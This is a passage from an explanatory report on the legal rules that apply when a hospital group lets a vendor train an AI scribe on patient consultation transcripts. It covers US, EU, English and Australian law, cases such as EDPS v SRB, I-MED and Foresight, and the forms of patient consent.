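| Twins in a bus crash that made the news | Not on the list by name, but may fall under the last item or the "actual knowledge" condition |
| Sertraline, past drinking, liver tests | May stay, because they are health facts and not identifiers |

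The last item on the list matters most for conversations, because patients mention details of their lives that no list could anticipate. HHS's example of the university president falls under this item. HHS also says that an identifier in free text must be removed if it is recognisable as one. "Newark, NJ" in an intake note may stay if nobody can tell whether it refers to the patient's home or the site of a car accident. A transcript would usually include the surrounding sentence, so this exception would seldom apply.

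Safe Harbor also requires that, after removing the identifiers, the custodian has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS defines this as "clear and direct knowledge". In one of its examples, a hospital knows that the press reported a patient's unusually large multiple birth. The Taskers' bus crash is similar. Knowing about research on re-identification does not count, so an administrator who had read Jiang and colleagues' experiment could still rely on Safe Harbor. Nobody will read all 100,000 transcripts, so the group may never notice which of them describe a recognisable person. Mrs Tasker's doctor would know that hers does, and lawyers could argue about whether the doctor's knowledge counts as the group's.

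It is safer to assume that unaltered audio of patients does not meet Safe Harbor. HIPAA does not define "voice print", which usually means a template that software computes from someone's voice, so a developer could argue that an ordinary recording is not one. But anyone with the recording can compute the template, and a voice could also count as a unique characteristic.

### Expert Determination

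The alternative standard relies on an expert's judgement instead of the list. A person with suitable statistical or scientific experience must determine that an anticipated recipient would have only a "very small" risk of identifying a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results, and HHS can ask to see them. HHS requires no particular degree and sets no numerical limit on the risk. An expert may remove details, make them more general or alter them slightly, then measure the risk again until it is low enough. Some experts put a time limit on their findings because technology and public data change.

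This flexibility can help if the vendor wants to link several visits by the same patient, using a code computed from the patient's record number. Safe Harbor would not allow this, because the code derives from PHI, but an expert could approve it if the hospital kept the cryptographic key secret.

The expert also has to consider who will receive the data. This is a problem for the hospital group because its vendor made the original recordings and may still hold them. An employee with access to both versions could match a de-identified transcript to the original by searching for a distinctive sentence. HHS says that a custodian has actual knowledge under Safe Harbor if it learns that the recipient has a table or other ready means of identifying patients. HHS also lets business associates de-identify data and keep using the result, so holding the originals cannot disqualify every vendor. But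 the group should keep the originals from the team training the model, and the expert should check this separation as well as the text.

### What changes once data are de-identified

De-identifying PHI is itself a use of PHI, according to HHS's *May a health information organization (HIO), acting as a business associate*, so the vendor needs permission in its contract to do it. One short clause giving that permission can have a very large effect, because once the data meet the de-identification standard, the vendor may use them "for any purpose", subject to other laws.

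Once data is de-identified, HIPAA no longer requires patient authorisation or notice, and it no longer limits the amount of data or the price. The hospital may ask the recipient to sign a data use agreement but does not have to. According to HHS's *If a CSP receives and maintains only information that has been de-identified*, a cloud company that stores only such data is not a business associate. If a hospital re-identifies a patient, the information becomes PHI again. A recipient outside HIPAA faces no penalty under the Privacy Rule for re-identifying a patient, so the contract has to prohibit it.

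Supporters of this approach point to research that would otherwise be too expensive or slow. HHS says that de-identification supports studies of treatments and policy, and that it designed Safe Harbor as a simple way for custodians to tell when data is adequately de-identified. Contacting the patients behind 100,000 visits would take months, and many would not reply. Clayton, Rose and colleagues (2025) note in *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications* that consent rates often differ between demographic groups, which can make a dataset less representative. They also report the view that consent does little to protect privacy, because a signature does not make the data more secure.

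Critics object that patients have no say in what happens to their words. Patients carry the remaining risk of being identified, yet may never learn that their data was shared. Clayton and colleagues report that people generally trust their clinicians and hospitals with their data more than they trust commercial companies. Under HIPAA, a hospital can give or sell de-identified conversations to a company that its patients would not have chosen.

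The arguments for skipping consent are much stronger than those for skipping notice. Asking permission leads to low response rates and unrepresentative samples, but a hospital can tell patients about a project without asking each of them to sign anything. The case for the rule also depends on what happens to the data afterwards. Clayton and colleagues describe CHoRUS, a US research network that pools existing records from 14 healthcare centres without consent. It de-identifies the records as far as practicable and requires researchers to work inside a controlled system from which they cannot download the data. A vendor that receives its own copy of the transcripts has no such limits unless the hospital writes them into the contract.

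### Platforms outside HIPAA

Many therapy apps and chatbots have no duties under HIPAA. The new transfer rules could move more hospital data outside HIPAA, which generally stops protecting a record once a patient has it sent to an independent app. Hughes (2026), in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*, reports that HHS's civil rights director expects the changes to improve data sharing and care. Patients may not realise that the protection ends. According to Sahha, the Senate committee removed from its bill a provision that would have required health apps to tell users that HIPAA does not protect their data.

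The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fills part of this gap. It can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices, including broken privacy promises, but it has no authority over most non-profit organisations. In 2023 it accused GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, of sending users' health information to Facebook, Google and other advertising companies. GoodRx agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and to stop sharing health data for advertising. The same year BetterHelp, an online counselling company, agreed to pay $7.8 million over similar allegations. BetterHelp had converted email addresses into codes before uploading them, but the FTC did not accept that this hid anyone's identity, because Facebook could match the codes to its own users.

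Both cases concerned advertising, so they don't settle whether a company may train a model on its users' conversations. But the FTC's reasoning would apply to a therapy platform that promised to use sessions only for care and then trained a chatbot on them. In 2024 the FTC also warned companies that quietly changing their terms to allow AI training could be unfair or deceptive, so a platform's old promises matter as much as its current policy.

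The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers many health apps that HIPAA does not. After a breach of identifiable health information, the company must tell the people affected, the FTC and sometimes the media. Breaches include sharing that users did not authorise as well as hacking, and the FTC first used the rule against GoodRx. A company that gave its users' chats to an outside AI developer without permission could have to report itself. Training its own model on the same chats would probably not count as a breach, because nobody outside the company would receive them.

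Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, which has applied to most companies since March 2024, requires consent to collect health data beyond what the requested service needs, separate consent to share it, and a signed authorisation to sell it. Consumers can sue over violations, which HIPAA does not allow. The act exempts PHI and PHI that has been de-identified under HIPAA's standards, so it affects a chatbot company much more than the hospital group.

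California regulates patient data even after de-identification. State law prohibits anyone from re-identifying such data, except for a few purposes such as treatment, research or testing the de-identification. If either party to a sale or licence does business in California, the contract must:

- state that the data include de-identified patient information;
- prohibit re-identification;
- stop the recipient from passing the data to anyone not bound by terms at least as strict.

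Businesses covered by California's consumer privacy law that sell or share de-identified patient data must say so in their privacy policies and name the HIPAA standard they used to de-identify it. The state's medical confidentiality law treats many mental health apps as healthcare providers, so it covers some apps that HIPAA does not.

### Sending data abroad

A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts transfers of Americans' sensitive data to "countries of concern", which include China, Russia and Iran. It also restricts transfers to companies and people with specified ties to those countries, wherever they are. For health data, the rule applies once transactions involve more than 10,000 Americans within 12 months. Unlike HIPAA, it makes no exception for de-identified, pseudonymised or encrypted data.

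The rule prohibits selling or licensing such data to a covered recipient. Employment, investment and vendor agreements that give covered people access are legal only with specified security measures, so a scribe vendor that employs engineers in China must check which data they can see. An American company that licenses the data to a buyer in any other foreign country must prohibit the buyer from reselling them to a covered recipient. The rule can also apply to trained models. One of its examples is a chatbot that can reproduce the health data used to train it. A company that knowingly licenses this chatbot to a covered recipient may be illegally providing access to the data.

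### What the hospital group can do

The group should start with its contract. If the contract doesn't authorise de-identification, the vendor cannot begin until the group agrees to change it. The group should also read its privacy notice, because HIPAA prohibits using PHI in ways that contradict the notice. A promise that staff would use recordings only to write notes would be a serious obstacle. An unlawful recording would be another, because removing a patient's name later does not undo a breach of state wiretap law.

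Next, the group should take out the addiction clinic's transcripts and any psychotherapy notes, and keep all the audio. Expert Determination suits the remaining text better than Safe Harbor. The conversations contain too many unusual details for Safe Harbor's fixed list of identifiers to cover, and the vendor may still have the originals. An expert can consider both problems, although the review will cost more and take longer.

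Once the transcripts meet the de-identification standard, the group can license them for money without breaking HIPAA's rule on sales. If it instead accepts a discount for letting the vendor de-identify the originals for the vendor's own use, someone could argue that the discount was payment for PHI. The group can reduce this risk by doing the de-identification itself or by paying the vendor to do it under a separate agreement. The licence should prohibit access from countries of concern and, if either party does business in California, include that state's terms.

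If the group does all this, federal law will probably let the vendor train its model without anyone asking or telling the patients, though HIPAA doesn't stop the group from telling them.

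## Checking what European, British and Australian law allows

Treating a French tourist does not make an Ohio clinic subject to European law. But if the hospital group also runs private clinics in Dublin, London and Sydney, and the vendor wants their transcripts too, the group has to check each country's rules separately, because meeting HIPAA's de-identification standard has no legal effect there.

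### The two grounds that European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly every organisation that handles personal data, so hospitals, therapy apps and chatbot companies face the same basic rules. It also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people there. An organisation needs a legal basis under Article 6 to use any personal data. Article 9 prohibits using health data unless one of its exceptions applies, so a project that trains AI on consultations needs both an Article 6 basis and an Article 9 exception.

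| Route | Ground under Article 6 | Exception under Article 9 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Consent | Explicit consent | Patients may refuse, or withdraw later |
| Research | Legitimate interests or a public task | Scientific research | EU or national law must provide for it and protect patients |
| Quality and safety of care | Usually a public task or a legal duty | Public interest in public health | EU or national law must provide for it, and a private product seldom fits |

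Companies that train AI often rely on legitimate interests. They must identify a lawful interest, show that they need the data to pursue it, and show that the interests of the people in the data do not override it. Improving a scribe's accuracy is a lawful interest, but the vendor would struggle to show that it needs 100,000 transcripts if 10,000 would do. Passing this test satisfies only Article 6. Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interests, so a project plan that mentions only this ground is incomplete.

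The research exception depends on national law, so it varies between countries. Irish regulations from 2018 make explicit consent a standard safeguard in health research. To proceed without it, researchers usually have to convince a national committee that the public interest in the research significantly outweighs the public interest in asking for consent. Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024 lets hospitals reuse their own treatment data for research and quality assurance without consent, but generally doesn't let them pass identifiable data to a company. The Dublin clinic therefore faces a stricter consent rule than a hospital in Berlin, although neither could simply send its transcripts to the vendor.

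The GDPR also bars a custodian from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, unless the patient consents or a specific law allows it. To judge compatibility, the custodian considers how closely the purposes are connected, its relationship with the patient, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for the patient and the safeguards in place. Building a commercial scribe, for example, has little connection with treating a patient's sprained ankle. The GDPR presumes that scientific research is compatible with the original purpose if the custodian applies safeguards such as pseudonymisation, but the researchers still need an Article 9 exception.

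This gives the vendor a good reason to describe its project as research. The GDPR does not define the term, but its preamble gives it a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, argued in 2020 that genuine research follows ethical standards and aims to add to society's knowledge rather than mainly serve private interests. A published study of how well scribes understand patients with strong accents would probably qualify, but routine product tuning with no published results probably would not.

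Whichever route the group takes, it must tell its Dublin patients about the new purpose before training begins. It must also assess the risks in writing, because the GDPR requires this for large-scale use of health data.

### Who could identify the patient?

The GDPR does not apply to information that no longer relates to an identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, a custodian considers every means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and technology available. Pseudonymised data are hard to classify under this test because one organisation may hold the key to the codes while another has only the coded data. European regulators had tended to treat such data as personal for everyone as long as anyone kept the key, according to Mondaq's *It's nothing personal*, a legal commentary for businesses.

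The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected that view in September 2025 in EDPS v SRB. After a Spanish bank failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, invited the bank's shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte, and the EDPS agreed with them. A lower court annulled the EDPS's decision, but the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and sent the case back.

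The press release, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), summarises three findings, and each of them matters for conversations:

- Opinions are "necessarily closely linked" to the person who holds them, so the EDPS did not have to analyse the comments' content, purpose and effects to conclude that they related to their authors. Patients express opinions throughout a consultation. A vendor could not easily argue that a complaint about a drug's side effects is only information about the drug.
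- Pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case. Pseudonymisation may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, depending on the circumstances.
- The duty to tell people who will receive their data arises when the organisation collects the data, and depends on whether that organisation can identify them. The SRB therefore had to mention Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify anyone.

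The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data in the same way.

The sprained-ankle transcript from the first section remains personal data for the clinic, because the clinic keeps the list of codes. A university laboratory that receives only the transcript may be able to treat it as anonymous if it has no realistic way to obtain the list or identify the patient by other means. The vendor has a weaker case for doing so if it still has the original recording, because its staff could match the two. Mrs Tasker's transcript would probably be personal data even for the laboratory, since an online search for the bus crash could lead to her family. Companies that cite the ruling often focus on who holds the list of codes, but with conversations they also have to consider whether what patients said could identify them.

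A recipient's promise not to identify anyone helps, but it may not be enough, because a private contract is weaker than a legal prohibition. The Court has held in earlier cases that a means of identification doesn't count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, cost and labour that the risk is insignificant. The recipient must also consider where the data go next, because a transcript can become personal data again when it reaches somebody with more information.

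The ruling brings European law somewhat closer to the American approach, since both now allow a recipient to hold coded patient data outside the main privacy law. But European law still requires the Dublin clinic to tell patients who receives their transcripts, even if the recipient can't identify them, while HIPAA has no such requirement for de-identified data.

### When the model itself is anonymous

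Deleting the transcripts after training does not necessarily end the vendor's duties, because the model may retain some information from them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and that regulators should judge each claim of anonymity individually (EDPB, 2024). The opinion, which the Irish regulator requested, addresses some developers' argument that a model contains only numbers and therefore no personal data.

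A model counts as anonymous if two likelihoods are both insignificant. The first is that someone could extract personal data about people in its training set directly from the model, including by statistical inference. The second is that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. As with transcripts, the regulator considers all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. A vendor that offers its model only through a website might therefore have a better argument that its model is anonymous than one that publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because outsiders can run more kinds of attack on a published model.

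The vendor has to support its claim with evidence. Under the opinion, regulators should examine how the developer chose and reduced the training data, whether it used techniques that limit what a model can memorise, and how the model performed against known attacks. An assurance that engineers removed names before training is relevant but not sufficient. The group can ask for the same evidence before signing, and a vendor that has none for its existing models is unlikely to produce it for a new one.

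The EDPB also considered models whose developers had used personal data unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data, the original breach can make later use unlawful too, and a regulator may order the developer to correct or delete the model. A company that buys such a model must make appropriate checks on how the developer trained it. But if the developer can show that the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, despite the earlier breach. This seems generous to developers who break the rules and then anonymise the model, although regulators can still punish the original breach.

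The EDPB's opinion on AI models gives less help with patient consultations than its subject suggests. It explains at length how developers can rely on legitimate interests, but Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* points out that it doesn't cover special category data, which includes health data, or whether a new use of data is compatible with the purpose it was collected for. A vendor may cite the opinion to show that European regulators accept legitimate interests in principle as a basis for training, but the vendor also needs an Article 9 exception, which the opinion doesn't address.

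### The Digital Omnibus is not law yet

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The part that would amend the GDPR has not passed, though a vendor might also tell the group that Europe is about to relax these rules. The part that postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act has been in force since July 2026.

The Commission wanted the definition of personal data to take account of the recipient's point of view. The EDPB and the EDPS objected, and the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymisation instead. This may be less of a departure from the Commission's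 proposal than it sounds. Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, describes an earlier compromise that also kept the definition but added that pseudonymised data are not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual.

The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that a new article would expressly allow developers to use personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. Developers often do this already, but lawyers dispute whether the law allows it. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) says that people would keep their right to object. The campaign group noyb says in *AI* (2026) that the change creates "massive loopholes for AI".

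This argument has more to do with social media posts than with medical consultations, because a second proposal deals with sensitive data. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes it as a new exception to Article 9 for health and other sensitive data that end up in training sets. A June 2026 draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), limited the exception to sensitive data that are present incidentally, and ruled it out where the developer needs such data for its purpose. Later texts have replaced that draft, but the limit is important because, under it, the exception would not help the hospital group's vendor, who wants the transcripts for their health content, though it could help the developer of a general chatbot whose web data happened to include a patient's forum post.

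William Fry's *Insights From The EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) describes several proposed changes that could make scientific research easier if the package passes. The June draft accepted that research may serve commercial interests, as long as it is independent and adds to general knowledge. A vendor that planned to publish its methods would benefit more than one that planned to keep them secret.

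The Council cannot change the law without the European Parliament, which has not settled its own position. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart. Rudl expected a position in February 2027, but that date may slip. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, a report by Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation that supports the package, said that Parliament had paused its talks because its largest party, the centre-right EPP, was divided. The group should apply the GDPR as it stands, and could agree to review the Dublin decision if the law changes.

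### Applying under the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation will let developers apply to a public authority for health data instead of negotiating with each hospital. It entered into force in March 2025, but most of its rules on secondary use apply only from 26 March 2029, so nobody can use this route yet. Finland has run a similar national permit system since 2020.

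The regulation lists the kinds of data that holders must make available, starting with electronic health records. A transcript that the Dublin clinic stores in a patient's record would probably be covered. A recording that exists only on the vendor's servers is less certain to be covered, though companies as well as hospitals can be data holders. The requirement will extend to some other categories, including genetic data and clinical trial data, in March 2031.

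Developers may apply to use the data for scientific research related to health or care, which expressly includes training, testing and evaluating algorithms. The research must contribute to public health or to the quality and safety of care, and aim to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. An AI scribe could qualify if it improved medical records. The regulation prohibits using the data to make decisions that harm people, to set insurance premiums or refuse cover, to advertise, or to develop harmful products such as tobacco. These prohibitions address some of the group harms that de-identification does not prevent.

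An application by the vendor would go roughly as follows:

1. The vendor looks for suitable data in a public catalogue and applies to the national health data access body. It describes its purpose, the data it needs, the expected benefits and its safeguards.
2. The vendor normally receives anonymised data. If it wants pseudonymised data, it has to explain why anonymised data would not work.
3. The access body decides within three months, which it can extend by another three. Its permit lasts for up to ten years, and it can extend the permit once.
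4. The clinic has up to three months to deliver the data to the access body. Within another two months, the body makes them available in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that records what users do.
5. The vendor trains its model inside that system. It may not try to identify anyone, and may download only non-personal data.
6. The vendor publishes its results within 18 months of finishing the work, and the access body deletes the data from the system within six months of the permit's expiry.

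Step 5 could cause difficulties for the vendor because a trained model may itself contain personal data, in which case it could not leave the secure environment. The regulation has no separate test for models, so access bodies will probably turn to the EDPB's opinion. A vendor should therefore plan its memorisation tests before paying for months of computing, since it might not be able to take the resulting model out.

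The regulation replaces individual consent with a right to opt out. Patients will be able to refuse secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and to change their minds later. Opting out keeps their data out of any permits issued afterwards, but projects that already have a permit can continue to use it. Countries may let public bodies override an opt-out for certain important public purposes, but a vendor working on a commercial scribe could not expect to rely on this exception.

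The system takes some control away from hospitals as well as from patients. Under HIPAA, the group can refuse the vendor for any reason, including distrust. Once the European rules apply, the Dublin clinic will have to supply the data they cover to any developer with a valid permit. A public authority may protect patients better than a hospital that needs money, because the authority has no interest in selling the data, but only if it has enough skilled staff to examine the applications.

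### England's duty of confidentiality and the Foresight dispute

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its domestic law after leaving the EU and has since amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 states that research can be scientific even if it is commercial, which makes the research route somewhat easier for companies than in the EU. Under the information regulator's guidance on anonymisation, the same data can identify people when one organisation holds it but not when another does. British courts may take EDPS v SRB into account but are not bound by it.

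Doctors also owe patients a duty of confidentiality, which judges developed separately from data protection law. A clinic has to satisfy both. Patients who see a doctor implicitly agree to let other staff involved in their care read their records, but not to let a company train a model on those records. The clinic can ask for consent or anonymise the data. In December 1999, in a case about pharmacists who sold prescription data, the Court of Appeal held that disclosing properly anonymised information did not breach patients' confidence.

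In England and Wales, a custodian can also apply to use confidential information without consent under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006. The Confidentiality Advisory Group, a panel of professionals and members of the public, considers whether the project has a medical purpose in the public interest, whether asking patients for consent is practicable, and whether anonymised data would be enough. For research, the Health Research Authority decides after considering the group's advice. Approval sets aside the duty of confidentiality only for the use described, and data protection law still applies. The vendor would have trouble meeting these conditions because its offer to work from transcripts without names suggests that it does not need confidential information.

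England's national data opt-out lets patients refuse to have their confidential information used for research and planning. It doesn't apply to anonymous data or to a particular project they have consented to. It covers care that public bodies fund or arrange, so it would not protect the private patients of the group's London clinic. Patients can also ask their general practitioner (GP) not to share their records outside the practice except for their own care.

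The National Health Service (NHS) has further rules for ambient scribes. In April 2025, NHS England published guidance that requires organisations to assess clinical safety and data protection before they use a scribe, and to tell patients about it. Under the guidance, software that summarises consultations is likely to count as a medical device, which the supplier must register. Two months later, NHS England warned hospitals and GPs about suppliers whose products did not comply. These rules deal mainly with using a scribe in care. Keeping the transcripts to train AI is a different purpose, and patients' implied consent to treatment does not cover it.

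Foresight is an example of how a project can face problems over the purpose for which it uses data, even when the data never leave a secure system. Researchers at University College London and King's College London built the model to predict patients' next medical events, such as a hospital admission or a new diagnosis. In 2025 they described a pilot trained on records from about 57 million people in England, covering about 10 billion events such as diagnoses and hospital visits. The researchers worked inside NHS England's secure data environment. Because the data were de-identified, the national opt-out did not apply.

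GPs had supplied some of the records during the pandemic for research on COVID-19. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that NHS England had not consulted it about using them to train an AI model, and questioned whether the project stayed within the original purpose. It asked NHS England to stop the work and refer itself to the information regulator. In the project's defence, it had been approved as COVID-19 research and had strong security. NHS England paused the project in June 2025. It is still paused according to the public record, and a custodian who wants to cite Foresight as a precedent should confirm its status with NHS England.

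The doctors objected that NHS England had used records that GPs had supplied for a narrower purpose. They did not claim that anyone had identified a patient, so keeping the records on secure computers does not resolve their objection. Foresight used coded events rather than conversations, but the same complaint could arise in London if the group's doctors learned from a newspaper that their consultations had trained a commercial product. The group should consult its doctors before it decides.

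### Australia's "reasonably expected" test and the I-MED inquiry

Australia's Privacy Act covers private healthcare providers of any size, while state laws generally govern public hospitals. Under the Act, a provider that collected health information for one purpose may use it for another if the patient consents, or if the new purpose is directly related to the original one and the patient would reasonably expect the use. The Act also allows some other uses without consent, including research relevant to public health when getting consent is impracticable and the researchers follow approved guidelines.

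Patients in Sydney would reasonably expect their clinic to check its notes for errors, but few would expect a software company to train its next product on their consultations. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator, wrote in its 2024 guidance on generative AI that developers will often find it hard to show that people expected such use. Adding a sentence about AI to the privacy policy years later would not change what patients expected at the time of their visit.

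The outcome of the regulator's best-known case on medical AI did not depend on this test. I-MED, Australia's largest radiology company, had supplied patients' scans to Annalise.ai, a joint venture with the AI company Harrison.ai, to train software that helps doctors read scans. After the news site Crikey reported in 2024 that patients had not consented, the OAIC opened preliminary inquiries. In August 2025 it reported that I-MED had shared fewer than 30 million patient studies between 2020 and 2022, along with the radiologists' reports. Each study could contain several images.

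The commissioner, Carly Kind, closed the inquiries because she was satisfied that I-MED had de-identified the data well enough that they were no longer personal information. The Privacy Act therefore did not require I-MED to show that patients had consented or would have expected the use. Several steps supported her conclusion:

- I-MED scanned the records with text-recognition software and removed text from the images, including around their edges.
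- It replaced patient numbers with scrambled codes, shifted dates by random amounts, and grouped some details so that unusual patients would not stand out.
- Its contract prohibited Annalise.ai from re-identifying anyone, and required it to report any personal information that it received by mistake.
- Annalise.ai stored the data in a secure environment with limited access.

A small number of records with personal information got through the process, and the companies dealt with them when they found them. The commissioner did not require I-MED to reduce the risk to zero. She relied on both the methods and the contractual controls, much as an American expert considers who will receive the data.

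The contractual controls would work equally well for conversations. The group could prohibit re-identification, keep the data in a separate system, and require the vendor to report any names it finds. It could also shift dates and replace record numbers in the same way. I-MED's success in removing text from scans is much less relevant, because identifying text on an X-ray tends to appear in predictable places and is separate from the part the software learns from. With transcripts, the software learns from the text itself, and a patient can mention identifying details, such as a bus crash, in any sentence. The radiologists' reports are closer to transcripts because they contain free text, but a report on a chest X-ray seldom describes the patient's job or family.

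The group's vendor also differs from I-MED in that it recorded the original conversations and may still hold them, whereas I-MED controlled the original records and sent a de-identified copy to another organisation. The I-MED case also has limited weight as a precedent, because the OAIC made only preliminary inquiries and no court reviewed the result. A vendor that cites the case should show that its own process is as good as I-MED's and explain how it would handle details that never appear on a scan.

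Recording raises a separate problem in Sydney. Several Australian states make it an offence to record a private conversation without consent, and the national regulator of health practitioners tells doctors to obtain informed consent before using a scribe that records such conversations. Consent to record for the patient's notes does not cover training, but without it the legality of the whole corpus would be in doubt.

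### How the systems compare

The table below compares the position of a company that wants to train a model on patients' conversations.

| System | Is consent necessary? | Can patients opt out? | Status of de-identified data |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (HIPAA) | Not once the data are de-identified; otherwise usually, unless an exception applies | No general right | Outside the Privacy Rule |
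| EU (GDPR) | Not always, but a project without it needs another ground under both Articles 6 and 9 | Patients can object to uses based on legitimate interests or a public task, with exceptions | Personal for anyone reasonably likely to be able to identify the patient; outside the GDPR only if anonymous |
| EU (European Health Data Space, from March 2029) | No; the developer needs a permit | Yes, with limited exceptions for public purposes | Anonymised by default; pseudonymised data stay in a secure environment |
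| England | Yes for confidential information, unless section 251 approval or another legal exception applies | Yes for publicly funded or arranged care, but not if the data are anonymous | Free of confidentiality and data protection duties only if anonymous in the recipient's hands |
| Australia | Yes, unless patients would reasonably expect a directly related use or another exception applies | No general right | Outside the Privacy Act if nobody is reasonably identifiable |

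## Choosing a form of consent

The hospital group can ask patients for consent even where American law lets it release de-identified transcripts without it, and its Dublin clinic may have to ask. The vendor may reply that patients have already consented, and they probably have consented to something, but not necessarily to AI training.

### Treatment, recording, drafting and training

A patient can give or refuse four permissions:

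- to be treated;
- to be recorded;
- to have AI draft the note;
- to have the conversation train a model.

Hospitals often combine several kinds of consent in one form or one quick question, although they involve different risks and benefit different people. Consent to treatment covers what a doctor does to the patient's body. *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies* (Gerke and Simon, 2025) concludes that the American legal doctrine of informed consent probably doesn't require a doctor even to mention an AI scribe, because a scribe is not a treatment. A signed treatment form therefore doesn't show whether the patient would accept being recorded.

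Consent to recording has limits too. Gerke and Simon describe *US v Hollern*, in which patients had signed forms allowing a chiropractor to record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to teach other chiropractors to persuade patients to buy long courses of treatment, and a court convicted him under the federal wiretap law. Training a scribe is more respectable than sales coaching, but it also differs from what a patient expects "medical purposes" to mean.

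A patient who lets AI draft the note gets something in return, such as a doctor who looks at them instead of a keyboard, and the hospital can delete the recording afterwards. At Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, clinicians ask before recording and nobody keeps the audio, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Quality assurance informs large scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation*. Training mostly benefits the vendor and future patients, and requires someone to keep a copy. A hospital can have the drafting without the training. When Kaiser's doctors chose a scribe for their 2023 pilot, they wanted one that did not need their patients' data for training, as Robeznieks, in *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day*, reports. (Kaiser later changed vendors.)

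Psychotherapists already obtain these permissions separately when they use sessions to train people. Larrauri and colleagues point out that therapists may record a session to train or evaluate other therapists, usually less than once a year per patient. The therapist needs a consent form specifically for that purpose, and the patient can withdraw consent at any time.

A poster in the waiting room tells patients about a scribe but doesn't ask them to decide whether to accept it. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (2026), a comparison of official guidance on scribes, notes that an Australian health commission accepts such posters, while a checklist from Saskatchewan in Canada calls for express written consent.

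Patients can feel pressured to agree even when they are asked directly. In the invented case that Gerke and Simon discuss, a patient declines the scribe on a form because they want to ask about their drug use. An assistant tells them that most patients consent, and the doctor says, "I rely on this technology." The patient gives in and never asks about their drug use. If the same doctor also asked for permission to train a model, the patient's agreement would be very weak evidence that they were willing.

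### Forms of consent and their costs

Forms of consent differ mainly in how much patients know when they decide and in what happens if they say nothing. Patients who say nothing are included under an opt-out but not under an opt-in.

| Form | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Specific opt-in | The patient agrees to one described project | Staff must ask again for each project, and many patients never reply |
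| Broad consent | The patient agrees once to a range of future projects | Nobody can describe those projects yet |
| Dynamic consent | The patient follows projects through an app or website and can change their choices | Someone must run the system for years, and it suits people who are comfortable online |
| Meta consent | The patient chooses how to be asked in future, for example once for universities but every time for companies | Staff must track and obey many different preferences |
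| Opt-out | The custodian uses the data unless the patient objects | Patients who miss the notice never make a choice |
| Waiver | An ethics committee lets researchers proceed without asking | Patients have no say, and most commercial projects don't qualify |
| Terms of service | The user clicks "I agree" in order to use a product | Few people read the terms, and refusing can mean losing the service |

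Larrauri and colleagues consider terms of service the weakest of these. An opt-out is stronger if patients hear about it and can use it easily. In England, patients can register the national opt-out through an app or by telephone, email or post, and NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out* says the choice stays on their record after death. But an opt-out cannot replace a signed HIPAA authorisation, and it does not count as consent under the GDPR, which requires a clear affirmative act. An opt-out is useful only where the law would allow the project without consent.

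*Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on how many patients agree. It reviewed 15 studies of real requests to reuse health records for research. Across the opt-in studies, 90% of people gave broad consent and 79% consented to a specific study. The studies involved very different patients, so the gap may not be due to the form of consent. How staff asked seems to have mattered more. About 90% agreed when the request was part of registration or intake, 86% when someone asked them aloud, and 57% when asked by post.

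These figures support asking at the front desk, but a high rate there does not necessarily mean better consent, because someone filling in several forms before an appointment may sign the consent form without reading it.

### What a request for training must state

Patients need a description of the training before they can consent to it. Larrauri and colleagues want the consent request to explain, in accessible language, what data a company will use and derive, what it will develop, and through what commercial arrangements. Derived data may include things the patient never said, such as a likely diagnosis. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) reports that 101 of 103 patients rated who had access to recordings as important or very important to their decision, and 99 said the same about where the audio went.

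For the hospital group, a usable request would state:

- which data the vendor wants (transcript, audio, parts of the chart) and what it will infer from them;
- what the vendor will build, and whether it will sell it;
- who will receive or read the data, where, and for how long;
- what the vendor will pay or give the hospital;
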